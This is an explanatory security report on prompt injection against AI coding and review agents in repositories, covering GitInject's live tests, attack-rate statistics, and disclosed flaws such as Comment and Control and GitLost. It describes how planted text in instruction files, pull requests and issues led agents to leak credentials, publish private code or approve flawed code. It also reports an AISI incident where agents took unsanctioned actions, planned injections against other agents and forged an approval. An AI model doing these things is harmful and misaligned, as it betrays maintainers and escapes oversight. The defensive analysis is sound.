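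The account that posted a string may not have written it. GitHub copies a project's pull request template into each new pull request, including any hidden notes. In Nakibly and Babo's data, 60% of the items their AI classifiers kept consisted entirely of template text. Some templates contain instructions for contributors' agents. The OpenHands projects, for example, use a hidden note to tell agents not to edit the section that a person should fill in.

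Text in the format of a project's own agent may come from someone else. About two thirds of the confirmed cases were projects coordinating their own agents through hidden markers, such as a note that one agent has claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a bypassed check. They did not test whether the software reading these markers checks who posted them, and they saw no attack that copied a real one. In the inventory, a marker counts as an outsider's text unless the harness verifies its author.

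Logs make authorship harder to judge, because a program writes them but a contributor may have chosen the words. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) examined a workflow that gives Claude the logs of a failed build and asks it to fix the problem. The researchers planted text in a test's error message, and in all five runs from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. When they repeated the attempt from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the job, because a condition in the workflow relied on information that GitHub omits for forks. Only someone who could already push to the repository could therefore have used this route. A developer needs to check what starts each job to fill in the "who can write it" column correctly.

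For a developer who opens somebody else's repository, every string in it is an outsider's text, even the instruction file on the main branch, and the maintainers themselves could have planted an attack. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of two million popular repositories for such attacks and found them in four. These were two texts and their copies in renamed repositories. One encouraged models that read it to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other told coding agents to carry out a long installation and training procedure without asking the user for confirmation.

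### Agent instruction files

An agent instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, is a repository file that the harness loads as guidance. It typically describes how the project is organised, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that harnesses add these files to the model's prompt, and that agents often write the files themselves. Some file names are ambiguous, such as CONVENTIONS.md, which users of the Aider agent often choose for its guidance file but many other projects use for advice to human developers.

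*Agentic Much?* (2026) adds that developers often commit such files to the repository so the agent can consult them later and update them if necessary. An agent that updates its own guidance after reading strangers' issues could copy some of their text into it, where that text would have more authority than it had in an issue. A maintainer should therefore review the agent's changes to these files as carefully as changes from a stranger.

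*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents AIShellJack, a framework for testing attacks through coding rule files on two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers planted instructions in rule files from a popular public collection, then gave each editor an ordinary programming task in a matching project. The 314 planted instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods used in real attacks. The editors ran the unwanted command in 41% to 84% of tests, depending on the setup.

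Those rates come from 2025 versions of the editors, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they are mainly of historical interest. The researchers had set the editors to run commands without approval, and the attack needed a developer to import the poisoned file, which gave at least one person a chance to read it. But when an agent automatically reviews pull requests, a stranger can submit an instruction file and the agent may load it before anybody at the project has read it.

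### How GitInject tested the routes

Isbarov and colleagues tested this case on GitHub itself. For each run, their software created a temporary public repository, installed a workflow, and submitted an issue or pull request with planted text. It then waited for GitHub to run the job, checked the result and deleted the repository. If a successful attack would leave a trace, such as a credential in a comment, the software looked for it through GitHub's interface. A misled review leaves no such trace, so a model judged those cases and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

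The researchers used live workflows because simulations miss details of the runner that determine whether an attack works. To measure the difference, they ran 69 matched test cases through three existing simulators. Fourteen of the attacks succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, missed ten of those and predicted eight successes that did not happen on GitHub. The other two simulators missed all fourteen. One reason is that a real runner may have a credential stored on its disk that the simulated one lacks. The researchers note that these simulators were not designed to reproduce a runner, so the result mostly shows that a safe verdict from a simulator is weak evidence that a live workflow is safe.

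The main experiment covered five workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. No maintainer approved a run before it started. The researchers used the providers' published configurations, except that they changed the event that started Google's workflow so that the job could use the repository's secrets on outsiders' pull requests. Google documents this option with a security warning.

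Of the eleven named attacks, six used an agent instruction file, three used a pull request's description and two used an issue's body. The attacks were designed to expose credentials, mislead a review, reveal the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. The researchers ran each attack five times on every model they tried it with, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. Fifteen of 23 combinations of attack and workflow succeeded against at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack the researchers rated high severity.

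### The same instruction by two routes

A job that reviews a pull request usually fetches a copy of the project with the proposed change already applied. If the change adds an instruction file where the project's own guidance would be, the harness loads it before the model reads the rest of the pull request. The stranger's text then has the same authority as the maintainer's. Anthropic's GitHub action reinforces this by telling the model to always read and follow CLAUDE.md.

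The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded against each model, out of the number tried.

| Model | Through a pull request or issue body | Through an agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
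| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every injected instruction in a pull request or issue body, while seven of the nine obeyed equivalent instructions in an instruction file from the unmerged change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did both. Testing those four only with hostile pull request descriptions would have made them look safe.

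The comparison is convincing because the researchers kept the instruction the same and changed only the route. One attack targeted the key billed for use of Google's model. Against each of the three Gemini models, the instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request's description and worked in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. Across the seven models that obeyed instruction files, the file succeeded where the description failed in ten of fourteen such comparisons, and both routes worked in the other four.

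The count behind "refused every injected instruction" leaves out two sets of results. One is from an attack that ran up costs with a very long pull request description and a request for an equally long answer. It worked on all three of the otherwise resistant models the researchers tried it on: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The other is from tests of Cline's agent with GPT-4o mini. In one of those tests, an issue got the agent to list the owner's private repositories in public.

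These results do not show whether better models will solve the problem. The two models that resisted both routes, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were the newest tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini in the test, obeyed both instruction files. Isbarov and colleagues say that two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against three newer Claude models, and none of the models carried out the planted instructions. That does not settle the question either, because all of those attacks arrived in issues and pull requests.

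A model would probably also struggle to recognise the bad file reliably. Instruction files are useful because the agent follows them, and once the harness has loaded a stranger's file as the project's own, nothing in the prompt identifies its author. The harness has that information because it can distinguish an unmerged change from the main branch. This is a good reason to treat the result as a workflow flaw, even if some models resist the attack.

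### GitLab, Hugging Face and the limits of the test

Jobs on platforms other than GitHub can also fetch a stranger's files and start an agent among them. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One attack targeted a credential and the other targeted the reviewer's judgment. Both worked in all five runs on all three platforms when the planted text was in CLAUDE.md.

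Results varied more for the pull request description. Both attacks failed in every run on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the credential attack succeeded in all five runs and the attack on the review succeeded in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate the description from the operator's instructions the way the other two workflows do, but they did not examine its internals to check. If they are right, moving the same agent to another platform can change how much authority it gives a string.

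The researchers wrote these workflows themselves around Claude Code. The results therefore provide no evidence about GitLab Duo, GitLab's own assistant, or about platforms they did not try, such as Jenkins and Bitbucket.

Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about each result. The researchers calculate that no successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and five out of five with one as low as 56.6%. The difference between the routes is much more credible than any single result because it is consistent across models, but a zero in the table does not show that a model is safe. The researchers reported the flaws to the affected providers before publishing, so some results may since have changed.

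The experiment did not test planted text in code comments, commit messages, test data or dependencies, and Nakibly and Babo did not count attacks in commit messages or code. Disclosed flaws show that some of these routes can work. In one that Liu and colleagues describe, text in a source file led GitHub Copilot to change the editor's settings so that commands no longer needed approval. But these studies give no basis for ranking a code comment above or below a pull request description.

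The list of files that a harness loads as instructions also keeps growing. During the GitInject study, it expanded from Markdown guidance files to custom commands and custom tools in other formats. GitInject did not test these newer formats as attack routes. Since the provider decides what the harness loads, a maintainer should recheck the "loaded" rows of the inventory after updating the agent.

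### What the phrase does not mean

"Every string is attack surface" means that no kind of text can be left out of the inventory without a reason. Some strings are still more dangerous than others, depending on how much authority they have and how many people can write them. A stranger's issue has many possible authors but less authority than an instruction file that only maintainers can change. An instruction file from an unmerged pull request has both many possible authors and a lot of authority, so it deserves attention before anything else in the table.

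Hostile text appears to be rare, even though every string in a repository is attack surface. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. That is a lower bound, because they counted only hidden text and did not look for instructions in plain sight. The attacks were also concentrated on certain targets, with 19 of the 43 aimed at repositories belonging to six large technology companies. A small calendar library with no automated agents is probably an unlikely target today, but the risk is higher for a prominent project whose public workflow file shows exactly which agent it runs.

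Treating every string as attack surface doesn't mean a developer should try to clean each one with a word filter. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they excluded the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, and others were people discussing or testing prompt injection. A filter that blocked these matches would also have blocked security reports that maintainers most need to read.

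Attackers can also reword an attack to get past a filter, as David C warned. For AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues removed openly hostile terms such as "steal" from their planted instructions, and many still worked. Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each route. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, every paraphrase worked in an instruction file and failed in a pull request description, as the original wording had. They ran each paraphrase only once, but in this test only the route predicted the outcome.

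Some attacks contain nothing that looks like an attack on a computer. In one of Nakibly and Babo's cases, a small game's chat bot turned users' feature requests into issues for a coding agent to implement. One user requested a new command and a secret bonus for themselves. Anyone reading the request with the game's interests in mind could recognise it as a backdoor, but it was written as an ordinary specification.

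A language model can judge meaning better than a list of phrases can, but it still makes many mistakes. After the researchers removed template text, 1,019 items remained that their stronger classifier had labelled as attacks. Human reviewers confirmed only 32 of these. The classifier had put another 11 real attacks in a less serious category. This accuracy was good enough to help researchers search millions of items, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which strings an agent with a powerful token may read.

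### Settings that run code before the model reads anything

Some files in a repository are dangerous even if no model ever reads them. Developers' tools have settings that name a program to run, and a coding agent's harness may use those settings as it starts up. An attacker who controls the settings can then run their own code. This is a separate entry in the threat model from prompt injection, because the attack can work even if the model resists every planted instruction.

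The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight such flaws in seven agents, which the firm Manifold Security disclosed in September 2026. Git, the program that records a project's history, has a setting that names a helper program for detecting changed files. Many agents run Git in the background at startup to check the current branch and any changes, and Git then runs whatever program the repository's settings name. That program runs with the user's full privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

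The attack works only if the victim receives the repository as a set of files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. Heaton (2026) explains in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that an ordinary clone is safe because Git creates fresh settings on the user's machine. He found no report of anyone exploiting the flaw.

Goose, Cursor and Claude Code had fixes by the time of the disclosure, but Manifold found that Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable on 1 September, as was Claude Code through a second route. OpenAI published three vulnerability records for the same kind of flaw in Codex, with fixed versions available. The problem is older than coding agents, since Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors both had to fix similar flaws in their trust prompts. Anthropic changed Claude Code's startup in November 2025 to prevent the problem,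 but Manifold found the same behaviour again in a version from June 2026.

Cloning does not protect against dangerous settings in ordinary project files. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed that settings in a project could make Codex and Claude Code run a stranger's program after the user trusted the folder but before they typed anything. Criminals already use this general approach. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and the developers' editor then ran a task from the project. In another case, three malicious packages changed Claude Code's settings to run commands each time someone reopened the project.

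Codex now asks users to review such startup commands before they run, but the review covers only the command's definition, not the scripts it refers to. Datadog Security Labs got around the review with a different kind of setting. As with injected text, a list of known bad names will always be incomplete, because any program can define its own settings that run code. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project as equivalent to running its setup script. A maintainer of the calendar library who opens a stranger's copy in a coding agent should therefore assume that the stranger's code may have run before the prompt appears.

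## How often models follow planted instructions

For models of 2025 and 2026, published success rates for attacks that plant instructions in text the model reads range from zero to well over half. Some of that range reflects real differences between models. The rest comes from how testers calculated the rate. Some divided successes by the total number of attempts, while others asked whether an attacker succeeded at least once in 200 tries.

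### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan AI ran with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The models included the Claude 4.5 family, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

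Each of the 41 scenarios put an agent partway through an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to write, such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The agent worked on code in 15 scenarios, used tools for jobs such as shopping or handling email in 18, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots in 8. The attacker could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. For example, if the user had asked a coding agent to fix a bug, the attacker might have to make it insert a backdoor instead. The agent then had a single turn, which could include several rounds of tool calls.

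An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Software checked the first condition, and a language model checked the second. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the final message.

Attackers succeeded in 2.51% of attempts on coding scenarios, 3.13% on graphical interfaces and 4.82% on other tools. The researchers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, and they suspect that models have seen similar material in safety training. But attackers chose their own targets and spread their effort unevenly, so the lower rate for coding is only weak evidence that coding agents are safer than other agents.

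Attack success rates varied more between models than between settings. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded in only 4.8% of attempts on Kimi K2. Developers therefore can't use general benchmarks to find a resistant model.

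The 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is also an average over scenarios that varied a lot. At least one attack on the model succeeded in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates exclude four pilot scenarios.

For a repository, these rates are probably too low in one respect. They exclude attacks that the agent disclosed in its final message, but a pushed backdoor does damage even if the agent admits to it. If disclosed attacks are included, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In other respects, attacks were easier in the competition than in real life, because attackers saw the whole conversation and the organisers asked providers to turn off the filters that some normally run alongside their models.

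### Attacks that work on more than one model

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against the 13 models and two others. Models that can't read images got a slightly smaller set. The share of attacks that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Attacks carried over mainly from resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. By contrast, 0% of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

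So a developer gains little by switching to a less common model in the hope that attackers haven't practised on it. Moving to a newer model may help more. The collected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison is slightly biased against the older model, because 344 of the attacks were collected because they had worked on it.

The reruns also included each attack's original target. Many attacks failed the second time, which is a reason to distrust any result based on a single run, but at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models.

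### Tests of newer models

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, a classifier decides in place of the user whether each tool call may go ahead, and a separate check scans tool outputs for planted instructions. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

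| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The percentages fit 720 attempts per model, since 5.83% is 42 successes in 720. If the second row covers the same three Claude models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160. Almost all of the resistance therefore came from the models. Auto mode had at most a couple of successful attacks left to stop, so the test can't show how much it added.

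The comparison with Codex has some weaknesses. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection for both products, so neither company's built-in browser protections were running. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. The attackers had tuned their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not tested. Anthropic presents this as fair because no tested model had been the practice target. But a real attacker would practise on the model they wanted to beat, so the test probably understates what a determined attacker could do to any of the tested models.

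Willison (2026) said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger tried three variants of an attack five times each and got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs. Willison accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection because the model never followed planted instructions.

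In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval set up an assistant on OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6, and invited strangers to email it and try to make it reveal a secret file. Its instructions were never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email's contents. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had got the secret.

The emails were a weaker test than their number suggests. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), written after the first 4,000, describes mostly one-off attempts and argues that a patient attacker exchanging twenty emails with the assistant would be more dangerous. The assistant also came to expect attacks, which makes them easier to resist than a single planted sentence in a week of ordinary mail. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails as likely injections,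 and around the 500th it noted in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

The same model did much worse elsewhere, so a developer who knew only about the email challenge would have badly misjudged it. Vendors publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat took its figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the settings tested, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

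Later cards report large improvements. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks (those that change in response to the target's defences) on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reports that the closely related Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. In July's card for Opus 5, Anthropic lists prompt injection as the area of agent safety where the model improved most on Opus 4.8.

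TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against injections typed directly into a chat and higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Text in a repository falls into the second category.

### How to read a zero

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero, we can set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

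*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

If 720 independent attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 0.42%. It could be anywhere below that. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit when every attempt fails.

Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. Repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, so the attempts were not independent. If all ten runs of each scenario always agreed, the test would effectively contain only 72 attempts, and the same calculation would give 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4.1%, ten times as high.

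The real limit is somewhere between the two. In GitInject, all five runs of every attack on GitHub gave the same result, which suggests a limit near 4.1%. In the competition, many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them, which suggests that extra runs add some information. The evidence for any single scenario is much weaker, since ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

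These limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test. No formula can extend them to a better attack, or to an agent that reviews code when the test mostly covered something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### From one attempt to 500

A success rate per attempt becomes more useful when a maintainer combines it with the number of attempts. If the agent meets *n* planted instructions and obeys each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

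1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the calendar library's agent reviews 500 pull requests and every one contains an attack. If *p* is 0.42%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9958^500, or about 88%. If *p* is 0.01%, it is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. Both values of *p* are compatible with no successes in 720 attempts, so a maintainer who knows only that result can't tell which of the two risks the library faces.

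Most projects will see far fewer attacks than pull requests, and *n* should count only the attacks. If 5 of the 500 pull requests were hostile, the chance at the higher rate would drop to about 2%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It overestimates the chance for Claude Opus 4.6. If a first attempt works 17.8% of the time and later attempts are independent, an attacker should have a 79% chance of at least one success after eight tries. In the published test, reaching that level took 200 tries, probably because some scenarios were easy and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts at a hard one mostly failed.

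The formula can greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who adapts. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 counts every failed draft that participants wrote before finding an attack that worked. Once found, a working attack had at least an even chance of working again on a Claude or GPT model, so an attacker who has one doesn't need 500 pull requests.

The maintainer may also never see the failed drafts, because many projects publish the workflow that runs their agent and an attacker can test them on a copy. A project that has never seen a failed injection therefore can't conclude that nobody has been working on one. For a determined attacker, the safest assumption is that *p* could be high, whatever the benchmark average. The formula is better suited to crude attacks sent unchanged to many projects.

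### How often anyone tries

The other unknown is how many attacks a project will face. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After removing harmless matches such as tutorials and news articles, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

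Site operators had put about 81% of these injections on their own sites, often to protect their content from AI systems or to detect bots. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, came from users writing on somebody else's site, such as in a comment, which is the closest parallel to an issue filed by a stranger on GitHub.

Most of the injections were also crude. In a slightly larger collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and the most common was just an instruction to produce useless output. Khodayari and colleagues tested the effect in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models given the page as plain text, and fell to 0.2–1.1% when the page kept its structure. These injections were less effective than many in the competition, but a search for known phrases finds the crudest attacks most easily, so the attacks it missed may be more effective.

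Repositories seem to attract even fewer attempts. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a project that receives 500 issues, pull requests and comments a year would be attacked once every 6,600 years on average. This average is a poor guide for any particular project, because attackers concentrate on certain targets and can attack them as often as they like. Most projects will face no attacks in a given year.

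The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. The institute had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious was a malicious pull request to a real open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected.

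The agent also tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and execute them. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, the agent "planned a prompt injection to compromise other coding agents". A diagram in the report shows this injection hidden in an issue. The agent also left a fake bot message for the next AI agent, saying that the pull request had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it. Nakibly and Babo had worried about this kind of forged approval.

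AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It is now adding finer network controls to its cyber tests, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

The incident doesn't show how often agents will do this. AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. It is also unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to the diagram, the agent searched GitHub for keywords related to its task and picked a repository that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. A human attacker looking for something valuable would probably ignore a small project like the calendar library, but an agent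 searching this way could pick it because of a word in its name.

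## What a reviewing agent can leak or get wrong without changing code

An agent that only reads a public project's proposed changes and posts comments can still do harm, even though it can't push code and a maintainer can ignore anything it writes. It runs on a machine that may hold credentials, it may be able to read private repositories, and people act on its opinion of a change. Planted text can therefore make it publish a credential or private code, or tell the maintainer that a bad change is fine.

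### How a comment carries data out

An agent that comments in public can leak data without connecting to an attacker's server. The harness posts the comment to GitHub with its own token, and the attacker reads it on the public page. A firewall could block a connection to the attacker's server, but it can't block these comments without also stopping the agent from doing its job. Deleting the comment later may not help, since GitHub may already have emailed it to people following the thread.

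The runner for a review job typically holds a repository token and a key that model use is billed to. Isbarov and colleagues found that GitHub's standard step for fetching a project's files stores the token on the runner's disk by default, so it can be there even if the maintainer never put it there. Google's harness removes the model key from the environment of the commands its agent runs, but one of the attacks by Isbarov and colleagues recovered it from elsewhere on the same runner.

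Public posts can also disclose data on a large scale. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents leaked screenshots rather than review comments, but in both cases the agent normally posted its work where anyone could see it.

### Comment and Control

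Guan's attack on Anthropic's security reviewer was one of three that he disclosed in April 2026 with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called the method Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the usual term for the servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. In this method, both the attacker's instructions and the stolen secrets passed through GitHub. The table is based mainly on SecurityWeek's account.

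| Agent | Text that came in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request title | Credentials, in a review finding or the job's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | The full key for Google's model, in public |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | Credentials, despite GitHub's extra protections |

All three agents could run commands on the machine that held the secrets. The first two attacks needed no action from the victim, because the workflows started automatically. The Copilot attack needed somebody at the project to assign the issue to the agent.

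Copilot was the best protected of the three. GitHub filters the secrets available to the agent's commands, scans for secrets and restricts network access. Guan bypassed all of these protections, according to a copy of his post on ThreatCluster. Copilot can also write code, so it isn't purely a reviewer, and VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists both commits and comments as ways to get the stolen secrets out. The attack on Anthropic's reviewer is the closest example of an attack on an agent that only comments, and it shows that such an agent can leak credentials if it can also run commands.

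None of the three flaws had received a CVE number, according to securityv0 (2026). CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, and many teams rely on them to learn what they need to update. A maintainer who had installed one of these agents and watched only for CVE alerts would have received no alert about them. The vendors treated the flaws as product bugs, with the bounties and responses described earlier. A CVE entry would have been an awkward fit in one respect, since it normally identifies a faulty version of some software, whereas much of the danger here came from giving one job untrusted text, powerful tools and secrets.

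### GitLost

Comment and Control depended on credentials on the runner, but an agent with permission to read private code can leak it even when the runner has no credentials worth stealing. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security firm Noma demonstrated this in July 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets teams write automated jobs in plain language for an agent to carry out.

The workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. Its agent could read and comment on the issue, and could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Noma opened an issue in a public repository and worded it as an ordinary request from a sales executive. When an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The issue's author needed no access to the organisation. GitHub had guardrails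 against this kind of leak, but Noma tried different wordings until one got past them.

Levi calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more of the blame on the workflow's configuration. Both descriptions are reasonable, because somebody had given an agent that answers strangers in public access to private code, and GitHub's guardrails failed to prevent the leak. Either way, a developer can plan for the possibility that anyone who can read the agent's comments can also read anything the agent can.

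Noma suggested that GitHub add a warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. GitHub had not done so when The Next Web's *GitLost* covered the disclosure, and it had not responded to The Register's questions. Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* in September that nobody had reported a confirmed case of real exploitation. That is mildly reassuring, but an organisation would have to notice an odd comment on a public issue before it could report a case.

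The pattern was also more than a year old. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* credits Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner with the May 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server, which also began with a public issue. In October 2025, researchers disclosed CamoLeak, another leak of private source code, through Copilot's chat assistant (OECD, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, 2025).

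### An agent with a developer's own permissions

In GitLost, a maintainer could have found the excessive permission by reading the workflow's configuration. Excessive permissions are harder to find when a developer asks a personal coding agent to review a pull request, because the agent can usually open whatever the developer can.

A flaw disclosed in July 2026 affected developers who used AI agents to review pull requests on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting and building code. An attacker could hide text in a pull request as an invisible comment. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, explains that this text could make an agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. GajShield's *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* adds that the agent could enter projects closed to the attacker and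 leak what it found there. The flaw was in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, where one tool passed pull request descriptions to the agent without Microsoft's guardrail against prompt injection.

This is another confused deputy problem, but it exposes a colleague's whole account instead of a compiler's system directory. Adding the missing guardrail would help, but GitLost got past guardrails too. The case also shows that a project can have reviewing agents that appear in none of its workflow files. If the calendar library's maintainer also works for a bank and reviews strangers' pull requests with an agent logged in to both accounts, the threat model has to include the bank's code.

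### A review that missed what it had caught before

A reviewing agent with no secrets or private access can still give a false verdict. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with a pull request that added a security module to a web framework. The module took slightly longer to check a secret token when more of the guess was correct, so an attacker could gradually work out the token by measuring response times.

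The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file that narrowed what the reviewer should flag. Claude followed it, commenting that the module handled token comparison appropriately and raising only points unrelated to security. When the researchers ran the same review without the file, Claude caught the weakness. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model couldn't recognise this kind of flaw.

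The misled review was worse than no comment, because a maintainer who had wondered about that comparison would have found an explicit statement that it was fine.

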